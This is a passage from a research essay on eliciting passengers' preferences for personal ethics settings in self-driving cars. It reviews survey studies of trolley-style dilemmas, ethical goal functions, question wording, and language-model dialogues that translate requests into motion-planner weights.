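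This conclusion is plausible but partly an inference. The first question about buying didn't mention a choice of settings, or that the car might have to let somebody die. Some of the fall could be a reaction to learning about that possibility. A fairer comparison uses the people who would buy under at least one of the three mandates, about 77% of the British sample and 79% of the Japanese. If they would all still buy when other people's cars had different programs, offering a choice would attract many more buyers than any single mandate.

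In the UK, average willingness to buy a self-driving car, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.13 to 4.14 if all cars were required to save the greater number, and to 4.13 if all cars were required to save their occupants. Because the fall was almost the same under both rules, fear of being sacrificed cannot fully explain it.

Finally, respondents chose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000. Compared with a car that saved the greater number, British respondents on average disliked one that saved its occupants as much as a price rise of about £3,170, and one that saved pedestrians as much as a rise of £10,700. Japanese respondents on average disliked the car that saved its occupants as much as a rise of £6,470, but liked the one that saved pedestrians as much as a discount of £4,180. Neither average shows a willingness to pay extra for self-protection,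 although 65 of the 186 British respondents and 105 of the 346 Japanese preferred the car that saved its occupants to the one that saved the greater number. All the purchases were hypothetical, and neither sample was representative.

### Surveys of buyers and passengers in Asia

Other studies disagree about how much buyers want protection. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of research on cars that fit in with other road users, describes an online study by Joo and Kim. Respondents trusted "selfish" cars, which put their passengers first, more than cars that save the greater number, and would pay more for the selfish cars.

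Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about a car whose brakes fail in front of five pedestrians. The car can save them only by swerving, which kills either its passenger or another pedestrian. Respondents considered four algorithms. The first saved the greater number, the second always protected the passenger, and the third followed Leben's rule of minimising the highest individual risk. The fourth, a hybrid, protected the passenger over pedestrians but saved the greater number when only pedestrians were at risk.

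| Algorithm | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 55.7% | 44.1% |
| Protect the passenger | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Minimise the highest individual risk | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| Hybrid | 83.9% | 77.4% |

More than half of the respondents would not buy the selfish car, which always protected them. This doesn't fit the idea that buyers simply want to survive. Almost twice as many people would buy the hybrid as the selfish car, even though the two protect the passenger equally and differ only in crashes that don't threaten the passenger. Respondents may have disliked the blunt description of the selfish car more than its behaviour. Everyone also saw the hybrid last, after seeing the drawbacks of the other three cars. A passenger who rejects a "selfish" setting may still accept its consequences under another name, which is a reason to describe settings by what the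 car does.

*Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports two studies in which people imagined being the passenger. With one passenger and one pedestrian at risk, participants were more willing to use and trust a car that protected them than one that protected the pedestrian or chose at random. With several pedestrians at risk, they mostly had no preference. In Bonnefon's second study, support for protecting the passenger also weakened as the number of pedestrians grew.

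The most recent purchase study suggests that buyers care more about accident risk and legal liability than about whom the car protects. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 1,032 Koreans choose among cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, legal liability, personalisation of the algorithm, and whether the car protected the driver or a pedestrian. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on the average respondent's choice. Cars were considerably more attractive when accidents were less likely and when the manufacturer or software developer was liable. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver, so opposing preferences may have partly cancelled out in the average.

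### Innocent bystanders in Australia

Most of these surveys leave out the law. In *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues told 516 Australians the legal implications of each outcome in six dilemmas. Respondents could also choose to let the car decide at random, which was the most popular answer in five of the six.

In the first dilemma, the car could either drive off a cliff and kill its passenger or hit an innocent bystander. About 55% of respondents left it to chance. Of the 233 who made a choice, 66.5% sacrificed the passenger, whereas only 23% in the American survey approved of sacrificing one passenger to save one other person. The bystander's innocence may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that the Australian car would go over the cliff if it stayed on course, while the American car had to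 swerve to kill its passenger. People who dislike having a car actively kill somebody would spare the passenger in the American case and the bystander in the Australian one.

Neither side had a clear majority when the car had to choose between five passengers and five pedestrians crossing legally, or between three passengers and one pedestrian crossing legally. Respondents who owned a car with level 2 automation were more protective of passengers. In the cliff case, 26.2% of them would have the car hit the bystander, compared with 12.3% of other respondents. Early customers for a personal ethics setting may therefore ask for more protection than the general public.

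### The owner's morals or society's?

People are also divided about whose values the car should follow. *Choosing Ethics Over Morals* reports a 2019 survey of 1,473 students and employees at a large American university. Respondents chose whether autonomous technology should "learn your morals" or adopt society's ethics, as set by law or chosen by hundreds of thousands of people. Of the respondents, 54.4% chose their own morals and 45.6% chose society's ethics.

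Those who preferred society's ethics were slightly more willing to ride in driverless vehicles, averaging 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.92. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, sex, race, familiarity with the technology and general opinion of it. This gives little support to the idea that people will avoid driverless vehicles unless they can impose their own values. But the question did not mention crashes, and the campus sample was younger and better educated than the public.

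An earlier poll of Robohub's readers about Millar's tunnel problem had a similar split. According to Open Roboethics' *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, 44% wanted the passenger to decide and 33% wanted lawmakers to. Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety* adds that only 12% chose the manufacturer or designer. Robohub found that 27% of responses explaining a preference for lawmakers cited democratic legitimacy, and another 27% cited the need for one consistent set of rules. Readers who answer a poll on a robotics site don't represent passengers as a whole, but their reasons show that some people object to personal settings even for themselves.

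### Different reasons for the same choice

Percentages don't show why people answer as they do, and their reasons can matter more for a setting than their answers. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles. In one scenario, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as adding passengers or making someone a child, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

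Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake. Ten put the rules of the road first, and one of these said "roads are for cars, and the pedestrian way is for pedestrians". Ten talked about responsibility, and eight of them would not swerve in any version of the scenario, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Lin makes a similar argument about who introduces the risk. Five considered whether the people were good or valuable to society. Only three insisted on protecting the occupant, and one of them said companies think the same way.

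Each expert could give several reasons, and six avoided the question, so these counts can't be read as votes. The experts also worked mainly in Western countries. Still, the people who build these cars don't seem to share a view that they could program without asking anyone.

Lee, Kang and Lee (2022), in *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 33 Korean adults to think aloud about dilemmas based on real crashes. Fourteen reasoned mainly about the safety of their own vehicle, often because they felt responsible for their passengers. Ten focused on reducing deaths and on who was at fault, and one of them would accept an injury to prevent another person's death. Guilt was the central concern for the remaining nine. One said, "I do not want to hit and kill a person", and another worried about facing a dead passenger's family.

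Lee and colleagues found that people could choose the same outcome for different reasons, or different outcomes based on the same principle. Their two coders agreed only moderately on how to label the reasons, so the exact share of each reason is uncertain. Participants also imagined themselves as drivers, and someone who feels a driver's duty to protect passengers may not feel it when the car drives itself.

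Suppose the boulder case has two pedestrians on the pavement, and four people all say the car should hit the boulder and kill its one occupant. The table gives a plausible reason for each person's answer, based on the two sets of interviews, and the setting that would suit that reason.

| Reason | What might change the answer | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Two deaths are worse than one | Three people in the car | A weight of 0.5, with a planner that counts people |
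| Cars must stay on the road | Pedestrians who are in the road illegally | A ban on driving onto the pavement, whatever the weight |
| The occupant accepted the risk and the pedestrians did not | Very little | A weight below 0.5 |
| I could not live with having killed someone | A friend in the car, whose death would also cause guilt | A low weight when alone and a higher one with company |

A system that recorded only the answer would give all four people the same weight, which would be wrong for at least two of them. Asking why they gave that answer would distinguish them with less effort than posing many more dilemmas.

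### Is the gap between approval and purchase hypocrisy?

People told Bonnefon and colleagues that it was moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save others, but that they would rather buy one that protected its passengers. Calling this hypocrisy doesn't settle which answer a designer should use. If people praise sacrifice only to look good, their purchase answer is the sincere one, and the car should follow it as far as the law allows. But if they believe in sacrifice and make an exception for themselves, their own standard counts against the purchase answer, and the car should follow their moral answer.

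The American medians make the evidence for hypocrisy look stronger than it is. Many people gave much the same answer whether they were asked what was moral or what they would buy. The algorithm that sacrifices passengers still received a third of the points on the purchase question, and in Britain support for saving the greater number was only about ten percentage points lower on that question than on the moral one.

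A better explanation for much of the gap is that the two questions are about different things. Somebody can think that dying for ten strangers would be admirable without thinking that anyone is obliged to do it. A question about buying also brings in price, family, liability and whether the person wants a driverless car at all. The protective car's median was 50 in Bonnefon's third study, so much of the reluctance had nothing to do with sacrifice. On this reading, neither answer can be used as the car's setting, because the moral answer is about what would be best in a crash and the purchase answer is about whether to own the car. Choosing a setting requires asking a third question, about how the car should weigh its passenger's safety on a trip the passenger has already decided to take.

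People might also accept an impartial car if everyone else had to have one too. They would then be in the same position as Ana and Ben in the prisoner's dilemma. The fourth American study fits this, since respondents were happy for other people's cars to make the sacrifice. So does an experiment in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019). Participants were more likely to favour the greater number in a policy decision about driverless cars if they had first reasoned about a dilemma as if they didn't know which person in it they would be.

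However, if a demand for common rules explained the gap, a mandate should have made people more willing to buy. In the American, British and Japanese surveys, it made them less willing. This isn't conclusive, because the mandate questions described the sacrifice but didn't mention that other people's impartial cars would make respondents safer. A fair test would show people the figures from Ana and Ben's table and ask which rule they would accept for everyone.

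If people really did want fair rules, a passenger's choice for their own car would be a poor guide, because it would mostly reflect distrust of other riders. What people choose for all cars would be a better guide, and it would be up to legislators to use it to set the default and the upper limit. Within that limit, the car should follow what the passenger says about their own trip.

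## Choosing and wording the dilemmas

Most surveys so far were meant to measure public opinion. Questions for a car's motion planner must instead provide information about one passenger. This affects what the designer asks for, which details vary from question to question, and how each question describes the danger.

### A moral theory, general values or verdicts on cases

A designer can ask passengers to choose a moral theory, to rank general values or to judge particular cases.

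| What the designer asks for | What the passenger has to do | What the car still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A moral theory, such as utilitarianism | Understand the theory and recognise their own views in it | What the theory implies for each manoeuvre, including those with tiny risks |
| General values, such as benevolence | Rank a few familiar words | Whom the value covers and how much risk it justifies |
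| Verdicts on cases | Imagine a situation and choose | Which details decided the answer, and whether it holds in other situations |

Few passengers could name their own moral theory, so software would have to infer it. Seakgwa (2024) built three prototypes to do this in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*. One used questionnaires in philosophers' terms, another used short scenarios about values, and the third used thought experiments. In a test with 20 people, all three were acceptably easy to use and equally inaccurate. For at least some users, the assigned theory did not predict their moral judgments. The sample is too small to show that no such tool could work.

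Knowing the theories doesn't seem to help much. *Morality on the road* (2025) reports a survey of 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, who judged the behaviour of drivers in short stories. The researchers sorted them into virtue ethicists, deontologists and utilitarians, and expected differences such as utilitarians caring more about outcomes, but found none. The sorting was crude, though. The "virtue ethicists" agreed with utilitarian statements more strongly than the "utilitarians" did, averaging 5.93 on a seven-point scale against 5.53, so the labels may have hidden a real difference. But a designer would have to rely on similar labels.

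Values are easier to ask about. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) suggests that a preference for hedonism would tend to favour protecting the passenger, and one for benevolence would tend to favour pedestrians. But neither value specifies how much one person's risk should count against another's. "Benevolence" is also ambiguous about who benefits. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, on which Dignum draws, it means concern for people close to oneself, so a benevolent parent might want the car to protect the children in the back seat. Dignum adds that the same value can lead to different actions under different moral theories.

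Passengers need the least knowledge to answer questions about specific cases, and a case with numbers in it can directly narrow down how much weight they think the car should give their safety. But the interviews with experts and Korean drivers showed that one verdict can have several reasons, so the designer should also ask for the reason behind at least one answer.

### Which details people find relevant

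Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked 100 students and university staff which attributes should count when an automated car makes a decision. They took most of the attributes from biomedical ethics, which deals with comparable choices, such as who should receive a scarce medicine. Participants considered 11 pairs of scenarios, each with a critical version, in which serious harm was likely, and an ordinary version, in which it was not. In one critical scenario, the brakes fail as two pedestrians are using a crossing. Participants rated how relevant each attribute was in each scenario, from 1 to 5, and explained their ratings.

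| Attribute | Average in critical situations | Average in ordinary situations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Vulnerability, such as a disability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| The pedestrian's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Whether a person has already had a long life | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing at random | 2.39 | 2.03 |
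| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The clearest differences were that physical and psychological harm mattered more in critical situations, while obeying the law and avoiding damage to the car mattered more in ordinary ones. A passenger's answers about crashes may therefore not reliably show how they want the car to drive on a normal street, where safety has to be balanced against other concerns.

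Explanations are also useful because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who spares a child may think that the child deserves more years of life, that the child is less able to get out of the way, or that the parents' grief would be terrible. European law forbids a car to act on the first of these reasons but requires it to consider vulnerability. Swapping an adult for a child in a question doesn't reveal which reason people had, so a designer should leave age out or ask why it matters.

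The list has a serious gap for a passenger setting. The cars in the published examples are empty, and the attribute that Gros and colleagues call "self-preservation" refers only to the car's material value, so nobody had to weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's.

### From answers to an ethical goal function

Gros and colleagues collect these attributes for an ethical goal function, a formula that scores the likely result of each action so that the car can choose the action with the highest score. In its simplest form, the score *U* of a situation *s* is

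*U*(*s*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*A*₁(*s*)) + *w*₂*u*₂(*A*₂(*s*)) + …

Each *A* is the amount of one attribute in that situation, such as physical harm. The function *u* converts that amount into a score for how good or bad it is, and *w* is the attribute's weight. A cost function is the same kind of sum with penalties instead of scores. If one attribute were harm to the passenger and another were harm to third parties, the passenger weight would fix the ratio of their *w*s.

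Relevance ratings can't supply the weights, because a person can rate everything as highly relevant. People reveal their priorities only when they have to give up one thing for another. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, to each make 24 choices between two possible results of a car's action. Every result combined six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm.

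The researchers then looked for the weights that made the participants' choices most probable. Their goal function puts physical harm first. If one action leads to a serious injury or a death and the other to a minor injury at worst, the car takes the less harmful action. The weights apply only when both actions fall in the same harm category, and critical and ordinary situations have separate sets of weights.

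The final model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so one set of weights would fit many of them badly. This somewhat supports asking people individually, although people who answer inconsistently would also lower the agreement.

The weights need checking before anyone puts them in a car. In the fuller version of the critical model, an action's score fell by 1.15 if it caused a death instead of a severe injury, and by 1.87 if the car committed a severe traffic violation. A car using these weights would kill someone rather than severely injure them if avoiding the death required a severe traffic violation. This can't be what the participants wanted, because all of them said that physical harm should always count, and only 13% said the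 same about legality. The model probably could not cleanly separate the effects of so many overlapping details, and Gros and colleagues removed several terms for this reason. The problem would be worse with only a few answers from one passenger, so each new question should change only one detail.

When the researchers asked what was missing, many comments mentioned harm to the people in the car. Others mentioned context such as the weather and uncertainty about what would happen.

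### Crashes or ordinary traffic

A team at North Carolina State University designed its questions around everyday decisions, such as whether to run a red light. James (2023) describes the method in *NCSU researchers ditch ‘trolley problem’ to help autonomous vehicles make moral decisions*. The method uses the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, which says that people making moral judgments consider the character or intentions of the person acting (the agent), what the person does (the deed) and what results (the consequences).

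One of the team's stories is about a parent driving a child to school. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either brakes or speeds up at a yellow light. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Combining these three elements gives eight versions of the story. Each participant sees one version and rates the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10. Researchers can then compare the average ratings to calculate how much each element matters, without asking participants to explain their judgements.

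The philosophers in *Morality on the road* read a written version of the school run and a similar story about taking a cat to the vet. Obeying traffic rules raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. The cat story explained very little of the variation in the ratings, so the researchers repeated their analysis with the school run alone and obtained these averages:

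| | Brakes at the light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Abusive parent | 4.7 | 2.9 |

The design is a good model for passenger questions because it uses familiar situations and changes them systematically, but its content needs more adaptation. A driverless car has no character, and the nearest equivalent is probably the purpose of the trip, such as rushing an injured person to hospital. The stories also reveal the outcome. People tend to judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk, which philosophers call moral luck. A car has to act before the outcome is known, and *Morality on the road* recommends that future participants judge decisions by their expected consequences.

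A designer could keep the eight versions but vary different factors. In a story about passing a cyclist, the manoeuvre could protect either the passenger or the cyclist, keep to the road markings or cross them, and involve a larger or smaller risk. The answers would show how much the passenger cares about who benefits, separately from how much they care about rules.

Most questions should be about ordinary driving, because that is where the weight given to a passenger's safety has most of its effect. One or two questions about crashes are still worth including, because crashes are easier to imagine and can reveal a limit on the danger a passenger would accept, which questions about tiny risks can't.

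### Certain deaths or probabilities

The wording of the danger determines how much the planner can learn from an answer. Here is one dilemma in two forms:

- **Certain deaths.** A pedestrian stumbles into the road in front of your car. If the car stays on course, the pedestrian will die. If it swerves into a wall, you will die. Should it swerve?
- **Probabilities.** A pedestrian stumbles into the road in front of your car. If the car stays on course, the pedestrian has a 30 in 100 chance of dying. If it swerves into a wall, you have a 20 in 100 chance of dying. Should it swerve?

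When the deaths are certain, the switching point is 0.5. A "yes" suggests a passenger weight below 0.5, and a "no" suggests one above it, unless the person dislikes the idea of swerving. A planner can't tell from the answer whether the weight is 0.55 or 0.95. When the dilemma uses probabilities instead, the designer can move the switching point by changing one number. In the table, the pedestrian's risk stays at 30 in 100.

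| Your risk if the car swerves | Switching point |
|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 0.75 |
| 20 in 100 | 0.60 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.50 |
| 45 in 100 | 0.40 |
| 90 in 100 | 0.25 |

A passenger who would swerve at 20 in 100 but not at 30 in 100 has a weight between 0.50 and 0.60. Varying the number of pedestrians could also move the switching point, but the result would then depend on whether the passenger wants the car to consider how many people are at risk.

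Even when a question describes a death as certain, people may not believe it. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a car in virtual reality. In one series of trials, they could hit a group of two to seven pedestrians or drive off a cliff. A single switch in behaviour between four and five pedestrians described the results best, although about half the participants were willing to drive off the cliff to spare just two. Afterwards, some participants said the car had been too slow to kill anyone. One had hit the pedestrians to stop the car, expecting only to injure them.

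This kind of disbelief can greatly change what an answer means. Suppose somebody would drive off the cliff to save five pedestrians but not four. If every death is certain, this implies a passenger weight between 0.80 and 0.83. But if the driver thinks each pedestrian has only a 30% chance of dying, the same choices imply a weight between 0.55 and 0.60. Stating the probabilities reduces the need to guess what the person assumed.

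Passengers' answers may also depend on the size of the risks, not just their ratio. Risks of 30 in 100 to a stranger and 20 in 100 to the passenger have the same switching point as risks of 30 and 20 in 10 million, but a passenger might accept the tiny risk for the stranger's sake and refuse the one-in-five chance of death. The designer can test this by asking about the same ratio at both scales. If the answers differ, the planner needs a limit on the passenger's risk as well as a weight.

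Each question should also specify how severe the harm would be, at least whether it means death or serious injury, and use the same definition as the planner. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues noted in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) that studies of traffic dilemmas had not systematically examined the expected severity of a collision.

### Drawings, animations and virtual reality

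Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared flat drawings with 3D animations of the same scenes. In one ordinary scene, the car drives down a narrow one-way street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and has to decide how to position itself. One group of 103 people rated how relevant the attributes were from drawings, and another 101 people did so from animations. Both formats came with a written description.

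The largest change was in the relevance of damage to the car, which in ordinary situations averaged 3.81 with drawings and about 3.1 with animations. In the same situations, the relevance of physical harm rose slightly with animations, from 3.58 to 3.77. In critical situations, the relevance of the pedestrian's responsibility rose from 3.12 to 3.55. The researchers conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, in the sense of wanting to minimise harm. The first two changes fit this conclusion, but social status also became more relevant with animations, and it has little to do with minimising harm. The two groups also took part about a year apart, so the format may not be the only difference between them.

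People often misread ordinary scenes, which is more worrying for questions about everyday driving. With drawings, 60% recognised ordinary situations as not critical, but with animations only 50% did. For critical scenes, 83% and 81% judged correctly. A passenger who watches a film of a car approaching a pedestrian may expect a crash, and so answer a question about an emergency when the designer wanted to know about normal driving.

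Sütfeld and colleagues compared written descriptions with realistic scenes, and virtual reality with an ordinary screen. In two experiments with 85 and 93 participants, people chose which of two figures in the road to spare. The method made little difference. Across the conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. One of the two main exceptions was that participants in the second experiment valued elderly people more when they saw a realistic scene. The other was that preferences became weaker when participants had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to decide, perhaps because they made mistakes. Four seconds seemed to be enough time for them to decide.

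These results suggest that a car company can use text, perhaps with a simple drawing, and save the expense of virtual reality. But participants in the 2019 experiments always chose between two figures outside the car, so the findings may not apply to a question about the passenger's own safety.

### The passenger's or the pedestrian's viewpoint

The experiments also differ in where they place the participant. Gros and colleagues chose animation over virtual reality to keep people outside the scene. A headset would have put participants in the position of a driver or a pedestrian, and the researchers wanted impartial judgments about what the car should do. This is John Rawls's veil-of-ignorance reasoning, mentioned earlier.

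An observer's viewpoint suits a mandatory ethics setting, which has to be fair to everyone, better than it suits a personal one. Dignum notes that people choose differently when they imagine themselves as a member of the public than as the vehicle's owner, and the surveys in which respondents pictured a relative in the car or on the pavement found a similar change. A passenger who answers as an observer may therefore describe a rule they consider good for other people's cars but would not choose for their own.

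The designer should therefore word the main questions with "you" and put the passenger in the car. The designer can then repeat one of them with the roles reversed, so that the passenger is the cyclist and a stranger is in the car. If the answers conflict, the software should show both to the passenger and let them reconsider. It shouldn't average the answers, because someone whose answers imply a weight of 0.6 as a passenger and 0.2 as a cyclist would get 0.4, which they didn't choose in either role.

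### Whether people repeat their answers

All of this assumes that people have fairly stable preferences. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Researchers asked the same people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only their order. People did not always choose the same patient. In further kidney allocation research, participants changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when a case involved several competing considerations. Statistical models of a person's choices in different sessions also agreed less as time passed, so some of the change may not have been random error.

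Choosing between two patients is different from choosing between oneself and a stranger. Self-interest might make answers about a car more stable, or a recent near miss might make them less so. In Gros and colleagues' experiment with 24 choices, some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

A designer should plan for some inconsistency. If a passenger departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, a single question has a 15% chance of misleading the planner. Asking the question three times and taking the majority answer lowers that chance to about 6%. The 6% figure assumes the errors are independent, so the repeats should come on different days, when the passenger is less likely to remember the earlier answer.

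### Seven questions a designer could defend

The dilemmas below assume that the law caps the passenger weight at 0.5 and that the car offers the three positions suggested earlier: 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. The cyclist and the pedestrian are always adults obeying the law. The numbers are invented, and a real system would need numbers that match its planner's estimates.

1. *Your car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road with a stone wall on the other side. If it leaves the cyclist more room, it has to drive closer to the wall. In every 10 million passes like this, 5 fewer cyclists but 7 more passengers would be seriously hurt. Should it leave more room?* The switching point is about 0.42, so a "yes" points to 0.35 or 0.2.
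2. *Would you give the same answer if 3 fewer cyclists but 8 more passengers would be seriously hurt?* The switching point is now about 0.27. Somebody who would still leave more room probably wants 0.2.
3. *A pedestrian stumbles into the road. If the car stays on course, the pedestrian has a 50 in 100 chance of serious injury. If it swerves, you have a 70 in 100 chance. Should it swerve?* The ratio is the same as in question 1, so a different answer suggests that the passenger wants a different rule for emergencies.
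4. *What is the highest chance of your own death that the car may accept to save a stranger's life: none, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10, or no limit?* This gives the planner a ceiling.
5. *Would any of your answers change if a friend or a child were travelling with you?* A "yes" calls for a separate setting for those trips.
6. *What mattered most in your answer to question 1?* The reason may reveal that the passenger was thinking about traffic rules or blame, which a passenger weight can't represent.
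7. *Imagine that you are the cyclist in question 1 and a stranger is in the car. Should it leave you more room?* The answer doesn't change the setting by itself, but it gives the passenger a chance to reconsider.

The questions leave out the other person's age, sex and status. They also avoid words such as "selfish", which may have put off respondents in the Chinese survey. Some passengers should get a version of question 1 in which the car is already close to the wall and would have to move towards the cyclist, so that a general preference for staying on course isn't mistaken for generosity or self-protection.

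Anyone who answers "no" to question 1 but would leave more room in question 2 is refusing a better exchange and accepting a worse one. They probably misread the numbers, so the software should ask again before it estimates anything. Where the law allows weights above 0.5, the designer can add a reversed version of question 1, in which moving away from the wall means 5 fewer passengers and 7 more cyclists are seriously hurt. A passenger who wants the car to make that move has a weight above about 0.58.

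## Conducting the elicitation as a conversation

A car company could put these seven questions in an online form, or replace them with a slider that runs from "protect others" to "protect me". A slider takes a few seconds to set, but it works only if passengers already know what they want and what each position would make the car do. A form at least describes situations, but it has no box for someone whose answer is "yes, unless my children are with me".

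In a conversation, people can give reasons, exceptions and conditions, and the software can follow up on anything unclear. People may also form their view while answering, which psychologists call preference construction. When a choice is unfamiliar, people often have no preference to report, so they build one from more general values. Few passengers have considered how many extra passenger injuries they would accept to prevent one injury to a cyclist. The danger is that the software can steer the view it helps them form.

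### A dialogue that prompts reflection

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a conversation of this kind. They wanted to build a reward model for each person, meaning software that scores behaviour by that person's values so that another AI system can learn from the scores. In one of their two studies, nine people at the University of Waterloo decided whom a self-driving car should spare in crashes from the Moral Machine. A language model, the type of software behind chatbots, guided the conversation:

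1. The participant sees a few crashes that differ widely from one another, and explains in one to three sentences what the car should do in each.
2. The language model guesses which details the participant relied on, and suggests others to consider.
3. The participant says whether the guess is right and whether the other details matter. Anyone who has changed their mind can go back and explain the crashes again.
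4. The model predicts the participant's answers to a separate pool of crashes, and the software asks about the one where the prediction is least certain.

The model's certainty is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. Asking the participant adds little when the model gives "swerve" 0.99 and "stay on course" 0.01, but it is useful when the model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. In the full method, the last step repeats until the model's certainty is high across the whole pool, but the studies allowed only one round.

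The software gives the language model the entire conversation and a new crash scenario, and the model predicts what the passenger would choose, without deriving a formula from their answers.

In the other study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. Participants in both studies also labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked the predictions against 20 of those labels. The table shows how often each method's predictions matched the participants' labels. Each apple-picking score is the average of the accuracy for "respectful" and "disrespectful" behaviour, because one label was much more common.

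| Method | Apple picking | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection seems to help, but the evidence for car dilemmas is thin. A gain of 12 percentage points is between two and three crashes out of 20, and with only nine participants the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), reports the same participants and scores, so it adds no separate evidence, but it describes the comparison differently. In the 2024 version, the model without reflection received only what participants had written before they reflected,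 whereas in the 2025 version it also received the examples that the software chose later. If the 2024 version is right, some of the gain may come from having more examples.

For the car dilemmas, simple labelling did better than the conversation. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes, whereas the conversation took more than 18. The comparison slightly favours labelling, because participants labelled after the conversation, when they had already thought about the crashes. The conversation also covered only six crashes per person and relied on language models now several generations old.

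The conversations were more useful for finding out what people cared about and how they weighed it, neither of which a slider can record. Blair and colleagues identified nine considerations, one of which was putting passengers' safety first. Eight of the nine participants considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the traffic rules. Most participants ranked their considerations or attached conditions to them. For one, new factors started to matter when the first ones were equal on both sides.

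A passenger setting could therefore combine the two methods, using conversation to find passengers' reasons and conditions, and a few fixed numerical questions to find how much weight they give their own safety against other people's. Even perfect predictions of people's answers to Moral Machine crashes could not provide that weight, because every death in those crashes is certain. Blair and colleagues predicted answers but did not train a car to act on them.

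### Turning a request into planner weights

Other researchers have connected language models to driving software. Their systems elicit preferences about driving style, such as fast or gentle, but not about whose life comes first. They are still worth studying because a personal ethics setting also has to be translated from words into a form a planner can use.

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe each step of that process. Their motion planner adds up penalties for leaving the lane, missing the target speed, abrupt driving and collision risk. A request can change six weights and the target speed:

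1. The passenger asks for something in everyday words, such as "I'm feeling dizzy." In a real car, speech recognition would first have to turn a spoken request into text.
2. A language model receives the request, the current weights and a description of the traffic, and restates what the passenger wants.
3. The model chooses a whole number up to 10 for each weight, and a target speed.
4. It describes the change without technical terms. For the dizzy passenger, it promises gentler turns and no sudden acceleration or braking.
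5. The passenger approves the description or says what is wrong with it. A correction sends the model back to step 2, and the planner uses the new numbers only after the passenger approves.

The table shows some of the numbers the model chose. The second and third requests each followed an earlier one about running late.

| Request | Keeping to the target speed | Smooth acceleration | Collision risk | Target speed |
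|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 m/s |
| "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic." | 6 | 3 | 7 | 15 m/s |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 9 | 2 | 5 | 20 m/s |

The software then divides each number by the average of all six and multiplies it by a standard value set by engineers. This keeps the total penalty within a workable range, but changing one number also changes the other weights. For the dizzy passenger, the number for collision risk is 5 and the average is 5.83, so the weight on collision risk is 14% below its standard value. The passenger asked for a smoother ride and approved a description that didn't mention this reduction. The knob's fixed sum causes a similar problem, and an ethics setting would need a conversion that avoids both problems.

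If the probability of a collision exceeds 5%, the planner adds a very large penalty to the cost function, and neither the passenger nor the language model can change it. This is a good place for a safety limit, because no request can remove it, however it is worded.

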